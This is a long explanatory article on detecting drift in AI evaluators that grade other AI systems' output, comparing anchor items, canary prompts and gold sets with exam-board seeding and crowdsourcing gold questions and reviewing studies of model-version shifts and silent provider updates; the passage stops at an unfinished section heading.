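# Anchor items, canary prompts and gold sets for detecting drift in deployed AI evaluators

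## What AI evaluators do, and how human graders are checked with known items

An AI evaluator is a model, usually a large language model, that grades, ranks or flags the output of another AI system. Researchers also call it a judge or an autograder. The system being evaluated, or product, may be a chatbot, a summariser or an agent that books flights. Companies use evaluators because human graders are slow and expensive, and ordinary code can check only part of what matters. For example, code can confirm that a refund went through, but not that the chatbot explained it clearly.

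Evaluator drift is a lasting change in how a deployed evaluator grades the same items, beyond its normal variation from run to run. Product drift is a lasting change in the quality of the product's output. Both move the same reported number, so a company that watches only that number can mistake one for the other. Examination boards and testing companies have long dealt with the same problem in human graders, mainly by using known items, which are pieces of work whose grades were settled earlier.

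### What an evaluator takes in and returns

An evaluator needs at least an item to grade and instructions for grading it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual prompt templates. The template for single-item scoring tells the model to act as an expert evaluator, supplies a question and a response, and asks for some reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10. The template for pairwise comparison supplies two responses and asks which is better. A third template adds a reference answer, which helps when the evaluator may not know the facts. Many evaluators also use a rubric, a written statement of what earns each grade. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a growing practice of splitting the rubric into separate criteria and asking for a yes or no on each.

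Evaluators in commercial use take in much more. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) describes one that the communications company Dialpad tested on support conversations. It receives the product's instructions, the company's policies, the conversation, and a log of the product's calls to other software. It returns one of five verdicts on whether the product completed the task, a yes or no on whether the product made up any actions, and five ratings from 1 to 5. A fixed rule, rather than the evaluator, then uses these outputs to decide whether the product passes overall. To pass, the product must have resolved the issue, handed it over appropriately or recognised it as out of scope. It must also have a rating of at least 4 for following the workflow and have made up no actions.

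Under rules of this kind, a small change in an evaluator's strictness can produce a large change in the pass rate. If the evaluator gives a 3 for workflow where it used to give a 4, a pass becomes a fail. The judge in *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, uses a stricter rule. It works through a checklist and returns an overall verdict, a list of findings and a rationale, and a single failed finding, even one marked minor, fails the whole item.

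Some evaluators compare the product's answer with an expert's. In *SkillForge* (2026), a study of technical support for cloud computing, the AI judge receives a summary of the customer's ticket, the dialogue so far, a human expert's reply and the product's reply. It treats the expert's reply as one of several acceptable solutions. On a sample labelled by two domain experts, the judge agreed with their consensus more than 90% of the time. This high agreement does not guarantee that the judge will perform as well a month later.

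AI evaluators score public benchmarks and supply the reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to produce whatever earns high grades. Developers also use evaluators' scores to decide what to release. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at the bank Nubank in which a new version of a support agent reaches customers only if its evaluator scores hold steady or improve. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that teams keep running old test suites after launch, so that a falling score warns them of a fault. But a falling score is evidence of a fault in the product only if the grader's standard hasn't changed.

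### Five reasons for a pass rate to fall

Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot. Each week an evaluator grades a sample of the chatbot's answers pass or fail against a rubric. To pass, an answer must agree with the shop's policies, address the whole question and promise nothing the shop cannot deliver. The pass rate is 84% in March and 78% in April.

The chatbot may have got worse, perhaps because an engineer swapped its model or because its search over the help pages started to return out-of-date articles. This is the most obvious explanation for the number, and the shop built the evaluator to detect this kind of decline.

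The pass rate may also change because customers are asking different things. If the chatbot passes on 90% of delivery questions and 70% of refund questions, and traffic is 70% delivery and 30% refunds, the overall rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70%, or 84%. If refund questions rise to 60% of the traffic after a sale, the rate falls to 78%, even though the chatbot handles each kind of question as well as before.

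The evaluator's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds, may also change. A company that rents its evaluator from an AI provider may have no say in this. *Who Drifted* (2026) notes that a provider can alter an evaluator's scoring without notice by updating the model version or changing a prompt or policy.

An evaluator's instructions or serving settings can change while its weights stay the same. Serving settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the limit on how much text the model may read or write. Changing the instructions alone can greatly affect the verdicts. Gupta and colleagues kept the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini, but replaced a short handwritten prompt with one refined by an optimisation program. On an evaluator that checks the agent's use of card-delivery data, accuracy against human labels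 rose from 58% to 73%. With only two possible labels, a 15-point gain means that at least 15% of the verdicts changed. Although this was an improvement, it would have appeared on a live chart as an unexplained jump.

The last possibility is that people have changed their minds about what a good answer is. For example, the shop might shorten its refund window, or its support managers might decide that an answer about a late parcel must include a new delivery date. Once somebody adds the new standard to the rubric, answers that used to pass will correctly fail. If nobody updates the rubric, the pass rate will stay the same but will no longer measure whether answers meet the current standard, as the managers assume it does.

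A little algebra shows why the pass rate cannot sort these out by itself. Let *q* be the share of answers that qualified people would accept, *a* the chance that the evaluator passes an acceptable answer, and *b* the chance that it passes an unacceptable one. Then

pass rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

With *q* = 0.85, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.20, the pass rate is 84%. It drops to 78% if the product gets worse and *q* falls to 0.77, or if the evaluator gets stricter and *a* falls to 0.88, with the other values unchanged in each case. A larger weekly sample would measure the pass rate more precisely but would not show which change had caused the drop.

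### Anchor items, canary prompts and gold sets

To separate the causes, the shop needs anchor items, which it keeps unchanged and has the evaluator grade again from time to time. For each one, the shop stores everything the evaluator sees when grading (the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and any accompanying policy text), along with the earlier grades. It doesn't need to know the correct grade. Because a saved answer stays the same even if the chatbot gets worse or refund requests surge, a lasting change in its grade points to a change in the evaluator's weights, instructions or settings. The change doesn't show whether the new grade is better than the old one. An evaluator that starts to fail an answer it used to pass may have become too strict, or it may be catching a mistake it used to miss.

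A canary prompt is any fixed input, with or without a correct grade, that the operator sends repeatedly to see whether the response has changed. It could be a short item with an obvious verdict, or a request to restate the rubric. Because it costs little to run, the operator can send it every hour and so date a change closely. The evidence is coarse, though. The evaluator may word its rationale differently without changing its grades, which causes a false alarm. It may also answer the canary exactly as before while grading differently on long, disputed refund cases that look nothing like the canary. Canary prompts are unrelated to canary strings, which are unique markers that the makers of a dataset place in its files so that they can later find out whether the data leaked into a model's training.

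A gold set is a collection of items whose reference grades, called gold grades, were settled by qualified people. It shows the operator whether the evaluator is right and in which direction it errs, but it costs more than anchor items or canary prompts. For Nubank's evaluators, three operations analysts labelled every item and wrote down their reasons, and the majority label became the gold grade. Gupta and colleagues think a few hundred good labels are enough for one pass-or-fail evaluator.

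An evaluator can grade consistently without grading correctly. When Gupta and colleagues inspected the unoptimised GPT-4.1-mini on one of their tasks, it had given every test item the same label. (This is hard to reconcile with the 78% accuracy they report elsewhere for the handwritten prompt on the same task, since a constant answer would score about 51% on that data. The two results presumably come from different runs.) An evaluator that always gave the same label would pass every anchor and canary check indefinitely. Only a set of items with known grades, including examples of both grades, would reveal the problem.

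The same item can serve all these purposes if people have graded it and the operator keeps it fixed and sends it often. *Who Drifted* uses an anchor set of this kind, a fixed collection of items whose human labels are frozen before monitoring starts. Because the labels stay frozen, if the human standard later changes, an evaluator that follows the new standard will look wrong.

Terms vary in the older literature too. American testing companies use "validity responses" or "monitor responses" for what English exam boards call "seeds". In exam scoring, "anchor responses" are usually examples used to train graders rather than to track their performance.

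### Seeding candidates' papers

McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, gives a full account of how it works with people. McClellan directed human scoring research at ETS, the American testing organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE tests. Before they score anything that counts, raters study the rubric, practise on essays with known scores and sit a test of their own scoring, and they must requalify at the start of every shift. None of this earns them trust for the rest of the day. Experts pick out responses that are clear examples of each score level, at least two of them verify each score independently, and the scoring system mixes these responses into the raters' ordinary work. This is seeding. As far as possible nothing marks a seeded response as special, because the purpose is to observe the rater's normal behaviour. (Raters, and models, sometimes recognise a test item all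 the same.)

The result goes to the scoring leader, an experienced rater who supervises a team of perhaps six to ten. The leader discusses each wrong score with the rater, reviews more of the rater's finished work, and can order retraining or send the rater home. McClellan acknowledges that seeded responses are few and deliberately clear, so they are a weak test of how raters score borderline cases. To cover those, many programmes have two raters score the same randomly chosen papers, but raters who agree may both be making the same mistake.

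Examiners in English schools' national exams are checked in much the same way. According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), guidance from the regulator Ofqual, senior examiners agree marks for a selection of real answers before marking begins. The exam boards then mix these answers, called seeds, at random into the on-screen work without the examiner's knowledge. According to Ofqual's *Marking and moderation*, the senior examiners also set a tolerance around each definitive mark to allow for honest differences of judgement. An examiner who marks outside this tolerance may have to stop, either for retraining or permanently, and the board may re-mark or adjust the work already done. At WJEC, a Welsh board, a stopped examiner discusses the problem with a team leader or principal examiner and must mark further items before returning to live papers.

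Large-scale seeding produces a detailed record of human error. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) analyses an American English-language assessment in which seeded responses made up 5% of the scoring. The 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to seeded responses. On a scale from 0 to 2, they missed the expert score by 0.15 points on average, equivalent to a one-point error on about one response in seven. Individual raters varied noticeably from day to day, but as a group they did not become more or less accurate over time.

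### Scoring old papers again

Unlike a seeded response, which tests a grader against the right answer, trend scoring tests this year's graders against an earlier year's. Raters at a new sitting rescore a batch of papers from a previous one, and the programme compares the two sets of scores. The old papers are anchor items, as defined above. The old scores need not be correct, but if the new raters score the same papers differently, any comparison between the two years' pupils becomes unreliable.

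The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) depends on such comparisons because its purpose is to report how American pupils' achievement changes over the years. Its scoring system gives current scorers a pool of scored responses from the earlier assessment to score again, and reports how well the two sets of scores agree. According to NAEP's *Scoring Monitoring* (2008), each team's trainer is particularly responsible for watching this figure. When a team's agreement falls outside the acceptable range, the trainer and subject specialists look for the source, which may be one scorer who needs guidance or the training itself.

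So the remedy often applies to the whole group of graders. McClellan attributes drift in rescored papers to changes in training materials, training emphasis or staff, and prescribes a change in training. Another remedy is to correct the scores and leave the graders alone. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes programmes that take the average difference between the two groups of raters on the same responses and adjust the second sitting's scores by that amount. This makes the two sittings comparable, regardless of which group scored more accurately. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) is one of the studies of how best to calculate such differences.

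Sometimes the old score should change. McClellan gives the example of a science answer that called Pluto a planet, which was right until astronomers revised the definition. Retraining graders is not appropriate in that case. Content experts have to decide whether the question can still be used to compare one year with another. The operator of an AI evaluator faces the same decision about an anchor item whenever the policy behind it changes.

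### Gold questions for crowd workers

Crowdsourcing platforms, which pay large numbers of people small sums to label data online, automated the use of seeded items, or gold questions as they call them. Software, rather than a scoring leader, compares the worker's answer with the known one as soon as it arrives, shows the worker the correct answer after a mistake, and shuts out workers whose accuracy on gold questions falls too low. *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson et al., 2011), a paper from the platform CrowdFlower, describes how its team dealt with a shortage of gold questions by taking data with known answers and inserting errors of the kinds that workers commonly miss. Each of these questions could both test for a particular error and teach workers about it.

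The feedback has a cost that the exam boards avoid. A worker who has just seen the correction knows which question was the test.

### Monitoring people and machines together

Testing programmes used automated graders well before large language models. ETS used e-rater, a program that scores essays, alongside human raters on the TOEFL and GRE. Human raters were known to differ in severity and score inconsistently, but little was known about how well automated scoring performed. In *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters*, Wang and von Davier (2014) investigated several methods of monitoring both kinds of scoring and argued for a single standardised approach, applied over time and across testing programmes. The results were meant to help the programmes detect and correct changes in scoring severity. In *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated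 Scores for Spoken Responses*, Wang, Zechner and Sun (2018) extended this monitoring to speech using Shewhart charts, a tool from factory quality control that plots a measurement over time between limits based on its ordinary variation.

The proposal is useful because it treats neither the human nor the machine grader as the fixed standard. If their scores diverge, a testing programme that monitors only the machine will blame the machine. The proposal does not say what to do when a scoring program fails the check. A scoring leader can talk to a rater who has misread the rubric, but the owner of a scoring program has to alter or replace it and then check it again.

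### One grader in place of many

For an exam board, drift mostly occurs in individual examiners. Ofqual (2025) counted around 73,000 examiner contracts in a single year of English school examinations. NAEP's 2022 mathematics assessment had 128 scorers for about 2.06 million responses, or about 16,000 each. If one of those scorers had started to fail ten more responses in every hundred, the overall failure rate would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If a single AI evaluator grades every response, the same shift raises the overall rate by ten points at once, because no other graders dilute the error. There is also no other examiner to take over while the evaluator is corrected.

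A single grader is easier to examine, however. Palermo's 644,670 seeded scores come to only about 485 per rater, and one rater's scores are little evidence of how another rater grades. When one model does all the grading under the same instructions and settings, every known item is evidence about that model.

The operator can also ask an evaluator to grade the same item repeatedly, because a model that starts each call afresh doesn't remember the item as a human rater would. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026), a study of customer support, settles every case by majority vote over three separate calls to the evaluator. If a single call returns the right verdict 80% of the time and the calls vary independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But on an item that the evaluator gets wrong 80% of the time, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time.

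Repeating an evaluation therefore measures the evaluator's noise and can average it out, but it doesn't correct errors the evaluator makes consistently. Gupta and colleagues ran each of their evaluators five times. With its optimised prompt, the evaluator that checks whether the agent verified the customer's input scored 88.9% in every run. Its test set held about 27 items, so it made three mistakes each time.

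## What changes when an evaluator's model or instructions change

In the online shop example, the evaluator drifted by becoming stricter, and one number was enough to describe the change. Evaluators can also drift in ways that barely move the average grade, so anyone who replaces an evaluator's model or edits its instructions needs to know what else to look for in the anchor items' new grades.

The most detailed evidence comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026). It compares three pairs of successive open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. Both models in each pair scored the same machine-learning research proposals under the same instructions.

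### A moved scale, a changed order and lost resolution

Zhang and Yang describe the score that an evaluator gives to an item *x* as

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*).

Here *z*(*x*) is the evaluator's list of assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The list *w* gives each criterion's weight, so *w* · *z*(*x*) is a weighted total. The offset *b* raises or lowers every total by the same amount, and *g* converts totals into scores so that a higher total always gets a higher score. A new version of the evaluator may differ in *b*, *w* or *g*.

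Suppose the shop's evaluator scored answers out of 10, counting accuracy for 70% and completeness for 30%. An answer with 8 for accuracy and 4 for completeness gets 6.8, and an answer with 5 and 8 gets 5.9. If a new version scores every answer one point lower, they get 5.8 and 4.9. This changes the scale but not the order of the answers. The shop can calibrate by measuring the difference on anchor items and converting the old scores to the new scale.

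If the new version instead weights accuracy at 40% and completeness at 60%, the answers score 5.6 and 6.8, and their ranking reverses. When the ranking changes, no formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because two answers with the same old score may now get different scores. The shop has to rescore the old answers with the new evaluator or keep using the old one.

If *g* flattens, the evaluator may still detect differences between answers but give nearly all of them a 7. Recalibrating the scores can't restore the lost resolution. The shop should withhold the new version, at least until it finds instructions that spread the scores out again.

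Nobody observes *z*(*x*) directly, so the scores can show the kind of change but not which criterion gained importance. The formula assumes that both versions assess an item alike, but Zhang and Yang's data cast doubt on this. They had another model compare the written rationales for proposals whose scores had moved by at least a point. For two of the three pairs, the evaluator cited different defects in most of these cases.

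### Three updates to open-weight evaluators

Plans for automated evaluation often assume that newer versions will be harsher. Zhang and Yang tested this assumption, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they ran the evaluators. They derived the proposals from conference submissions that human reviewers had already rated for soundness. Forty-eight proposals served as anchor items: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. They used a wider pool of 220 proposals (300 for Mistral), sampled without regard to flaws, to check whether the anchor results held more generally. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores.

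| Update | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Pairs of proposals tied | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 86% | 59% |

Qwen alone shows that newer versions are not always harsher. Its change also comes closest to a shift in the scoring scale. When Zhang and Yang fitted a calibration to 40 or more proposals from the pool, it typically removed at least three-quarters of the difference in average scores. It did little for individual proposals, since even a line fitted to the whole pool accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far each score moved. Some of that variation is noise, because Qwen's changes on individual proposals correlated at only 0.25 between two scoring passes.

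Gemma's average score on the pool hardly changed, and the margin of error includes zero. But the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers liked least and 0.43 more lenient on the third they liked most. These shifts largely cancelled out in the average. They were probably an improvement, because the new version separated sound anchors from flawed ones far better than the old one, and its scores tracked the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than those of any other evaluator in the study. A change in how an evaluator ranks proposals can reflect better grading and still make its old and new scores incomparable.

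Mistral's new version gave 93% of the pool the same score. The average is also misleading here because it suggests only a moderate increase in leniency, which calibration could fix. Five proposals scored 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 have the same average as five that all score 6, but only the first set of scores helps anyone choose between them. The top 30% of 300 proposals is 90 places, and at most 21 proposals had a score other than the common one, so a tie-breaking rule filled at least 69 of the places. The new list replaced 59% of the old one, compared with about 70% for a list drawn at random.

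The new Mistral still wrote rationales specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones. It failed at turning its assessment into a number, so someone who spot-checked the rationales would have found nothing wrong.

Some turnover would have happened without any update. Zhang and Yang had every evaluator score the pool a second time, and the old Mistral replaced 38% of its own top 30% between the two passes. The new Mistral replaced only 2.7%, but this is weak evidence of consistent scoring because the same tie-breaking rule filled most of the places both times. They estimate that, beyond this background turnover, the update added about 12 percentage points for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma, even though Gemma's average moved least. These estimates come from a separate calculation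 and can't be derived from the table by subtraction.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compares the scores that twelve models gave 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions. All five updates shifted the scores by more than chance would explain, in no consistent direction. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than its predecessor.

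The average, which can miss changes in how essays are ranked, shows the problem here, but correlation with human scores does not. That correlation was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6, so a team that watched only this statistic would have seen a slight improvement. A uniform shift in scores leaves correlation unchanged. A school that used Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next would report a decline of 133 points even if its pupils wrote equally well. When Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 human-graded essays, this false decline disappeared on average.

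### Giving both versions the same facts

A newer model might grade differently because it has more information about the subject. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer. Zhang and Yang tested this with the Qwen and Gemma pairs by giving both versions the same packet of neutral facts about each of 128 proposals. A model from another family prepared the packets. The gap narrowed by 0.06 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

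The experiment included placebo packets because any extra text can change an evaluator's scores. These had the same form as the real packets but contained general statements about the research area, such as a definition of reinforcement learning, with no information about the proposal's merits. They narrowed the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations, at least as much as the real facts did, so the small effect seems to have come from the packets' format rather than the information in them.

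This result is limited because Zhang and Yang deliberately kept evaluative material out of the fact packets, so the packets covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had identified. They also tried short lists of defects, which covered 29% and appeared to narrow the gap for Qwen, but a planned repeat with Mistral found no effect. Evidence written by experts might still do better.

When a sound proposal came with a list of defects from a different proposal, the old Qwen lowered the proposal's score by 0.95 points and the new Qwen by 0.30. An update can therefore change how much misleading text affects an evaluator's scores, as well as how strictly it grades. Anchor items without misleading text would not detect the first kind of change.

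### Rewording the instructions

Zhang and Yang also tested whether the new Mistral's collapse depended on how they ran it. Changing the temperature made almost no difference, and about nine in ten anchors got the most common score at every setting. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning partly restored the spread, reducing that share to between 50% and 73%. The old Mistral scored much the same under both wordings. On 48 pieces of code, some with bugs inserted, the new version did not collapse, though it was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than the old one. Findings about an evaluator therefore apply to a particular model with particular instructions on a particular kind of work.

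Changing an evaluator's instructions can also cause drift. The experiments in *Who Drifted* produced drift both by substituting a smaller model and by giving the same model a stricter prompt. Even edits that preserve the meaning have some effect. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 evaluators 880 items under two equivalent wordings, for example asking whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". They also repeated one wording unchanged to subtract each evaluator's ordinary noise. Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when evaluators rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 3 to 6 points on tasks with two possible answers.

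Much of the difference comes from the width of the scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence ratings to high or low, the loss fell from 18 points to 7. Most of the changed ratings had moved by a single point, which is still enough to turn a pass into a fail under a rule like Dialpad's.

Smaller studies also found that wording matters, but they give no general figure for the size of its effect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two evaluators and found that switching to an equivalent prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a study of evaluators that grade how AI agents use software tools, found that minor edits to the wording shifted agreement with the reference grades by 1 to 5 percentage points. The size and sometimes the direction of the shift depended on which model graded and which model had produced the work.

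An evaluator may also ignore a change that should affect its grades. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criterion for 1,000 health conversations, so every verdict should have flipped. The verdict stayed the same in 83% of cases with Gemma and 68% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and faulty reversals may explain part of this. Still, if the shop shortens its refund window and updates the rubric, steady grades on the anchor items may mean that the evaluator has ignored the change. To check whether the evaluator applies the new policy, the shop needs items whose correct grade changes with it.

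Standard validation can miss a harmful edit to a rubric. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes natural-looking refinements that kept a rubric's original criteria and preserved the evaluators' benchmark performance. In the domains where the evaluators were meant to work, the same edits reduced accuracy by 27.9% in the worst case. Other models trained on the evaluators' preferences acquired the bias too. A company that tests a new rubric on a public benchmark learns little about how the evaluator will judge refund disputes unless the benchmark includes them.

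### Newer models and larger juries

A company might accept some drift in return for more accurate grading. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether larger or newer models graded more accurately on four datasets with reference judgments. They compared Qwen3 models ranging from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable gain. On LLMBar, a benchmark built to mislead evaluators, it raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. None of the nine comparisons between adjacent MiniMax releases showed a significant difference, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points.

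An evaluator's grades can change while its accuracy stays the same. Yang and colleagues used a test that counts the items only the old version got right and those only the new version got right, then checks whether one count is clearly larger. If an update corrects 40 verdicts and spoils 40 others, the test detects no difference and accuracy stays the same, although 80 verdicts have changed. An operator has to compare the two versions item by item to see this kind of drift.

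Yang and colleagues also tested majority votes over several evaluations, known as juries, and found that they helped very little. With the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% for one vote, 47.5% for three and 48.2% for five. These votes' errors had a correlation of about 0.95. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, *K* votes with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Five votes are therefore equivalent to 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.3 at 0.7, which is roughly the correlation among votes from a MiniMax model.

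Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. A jury drawn from a single model has the further weakness that an update to that model changes every vote at once, which makes it a poorer defence against drift.

### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new version of an evaluator replaces the old one. Both versions score a few dozen anchor items several times. The anchors must include some items known to be sound and some known to be flawed.

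The operator first checks that the new version can still tell the anchors apart, because the other measurements mean little if it can't. Zhang and Yang advise withholding the new version if it gives more than half of the anchors the same score, or if its average scores for sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations. The operator then compares how the two versions rank the anchors using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. If the versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a repeat run, the operator should rescore the old items or keep the old version. If the ranking holds but the versions disagree on whether to accept or reject more than 10% of the anchors, calibration should be enough.

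Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing results from the open-weight pairs, so those results cannot validate them. They therefore tried the audit on two later pairs of models accessed through an API. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored the anchors 0.45 standard deviations more strictly than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro scored them 0.42 standard deviations more leniently than V4 Flash. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, but 12.5% of decisions changed for the GPT pair and 16.7% for the DeepSeek pair. Zhang and Yang concluded that both cases called for calibration.

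The GPT diagnosis could be checked on the wider pool of 220 proposals, where the shift was larger, at 0.73 standard deviations, and the versions disagreed on 33% of decisions. Calibrating on the anchors cut the disagreement to 19%. Calibration does not help a team that takes the top 30%, because it preserves the order of the old scores, so the same proposals stay at the top.

The diagnosis is less certain than this suggests. Zhang and Yang's preset rule for the API pairs covered resolution and the accept-or-reject boundary but not the ranking. On the anchors, the two GPT versions agreed with each other at a tau of 0.85 and with themselves at 0.89 and 0.92. An operator following the full audit in order would therefore have stopped at the second step and rescored. All three open-weight pairs also fall short on this comparison, including Qwen, whose change Zhang and Yang treat as mainly a shift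 in scale. Because every measured update fails this threshold, it does not help an operator choose between remedies. Deciding beforehand how much reordering the application can tolerate would be more useful.

A small audit seems to be enough to detect large changes. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 well-chosen anchors gave the same diagnosis as the full set when the evaluator was healthy. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays under both versions had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, a 19-point change between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays.

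### Changes that nobody announces

An operator can run an audit before the switch only if they know it is coming. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the title of their paper, *Silent Updates*, to mean changes to a deployed AI system that materially affect its behaviour without public disclosure. These include changes to the weights, the prompt, a safety filter or the rule that decides which model handles a request.

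Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes with a canary prompt consisting of the letter "x". They sent it every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. Each request asked for one token (a word or piece of a word) and the log probabilities of the leading candidates, which measure how likely the model was to produce each one. These values vary slightly from call to call, but even a tiny amount of further training can shift their averages. In laboratory tests, the method detected small changes better than comparing answers did, and it would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

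Chauvin and colleagues flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at 7 of the 10 providers. Thirty-four of the changes were on open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the published weights do. They flagged none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Nobody confirmed the individual changes. Two providers declined to share details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so an evaluator might have drifted in each of the 37 cases, but none of them proves drift.

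A model's name offers only partial protection against unnoticed changes. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented names that customers could use to pin a fixed version. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in its published safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. It listed those releases publicly, but a customer who left the name unchanged in its software and didn't read the notes would have switched evaluators without deciding to. Better identification is feasible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployed version with a code computed from its contents, which customers can check later.

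Even a version that never changes can become unavailable. Sunkavalli was sending 12 fixed essays to every evaluator as canaries, and all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed because the provider withdrew access during the study. A missing evaluator is easy to notice. An evaluator that still answers but grades differently is harder to detect, and the evidence on such changes is incomplete. The researchers who measured grades chose which updates to study, from a small number of model families, and knew when each version changed. Chauvin and colleagues observed changes they had not chosen but collected no grades, so we cannot tell from their data how far an unannounced change moves an evaluator's verdicts.

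## Choosing the items and grades of a gold set

An audit like Zhang and Yang's needs items known to be sound or flawed, and someone has to find them and settle their grades. If the items are chosen poorly, the evaluator can drift on work the set doesn't cover while its results on the set stay steady.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how to choose a gold set's items and grades. Its gold sets are for evaluators that check how AI models report the news, including whether an answer cites good sources and whether it is politically neutral.

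### Drawing candidates from the workload

The shop can start with a random sample of its own logged conversations, including typos and half-finished questions. Goldfarb and colleagues collect real questions from forums and social media and barely edit them, because polished expert questions alone would miss important failures. They add expert-written questions to probe rare situations and synthetic ones to fill the remaining gaps. A public benchmark is a poor substitute for the shop's own conversations, as the rubric edits in *When Rubrics Backfire* showed.

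A gold set should not include items chosen because the evaluator recently got them wrong. Some of those mistakes were chance, so the evaluator would get a few of them right on the next run and seem to have improved without having changed. The set should also exclude items used to tune the evaluator's instructions, because they make it look more accurate than it is. For source quality, Goldfarb and colleagues refined their evaluator on about 230 citations and tested it on about 150 others.

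A random sample contains few of the rarer cases. If 85% of the chatbot's answers are acceptable, 200 random items include only about 30 unacceptable ones. If the evaluator wrongly passes 6 of those 30, its estimated rate of passing unacceptable answers is 20%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With 100 unacceptable items, the margin at the same rate would be about 8 points. The shop therefore stratifies the sample by sorting candidates by topic and likely grade, then drawing a set number from each group. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, has a gold set of 300 responses, 100 from each of three task families, balanced across the models that wrote them and the range of scores.

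Stratifying changes what the overall accuracy means. An evaluator that passes 95% of acceptable answers and fails 80% of unacceptable ones is right on 87.5% of a gold set split evenly between the two. On the shop's real workload, where most answers are acceptable, it is right about 93% of the time. The shop estimates the second figure by weighting the evaluator's accuracy on each group by that group's share of the workload.

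### A change confined to one topic

An operator who looks only at overall accuracy can miss drift even with a stratified gold set. Suppose 20 of 200 gold items concern refunds, and the evaluator is right 90% of the time on every topic. Its accuracy on refunds then falls to 60%. Mistakes on refund items rise from two to eight, and overall accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. If the error rate were still 10%, chance alone would produce overall accuracy that low about one time in ten, but it would produce eight or more mistakes on the refund items less than one time in 2,000.

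*Who Drifted* shows this problem in a simulation of product drift, where quality fell on one topic and one criterion. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the fall, even when the more expensive evaluator graded 30% of the items, but a monitor with a separate tally for each topic detected it at the same budgets. Averaging can hide evaluator drift in the same way. Each extra tally adds another chance of a false alarm, though, so the shop should keep the topics few and broad.

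### What different items can detect

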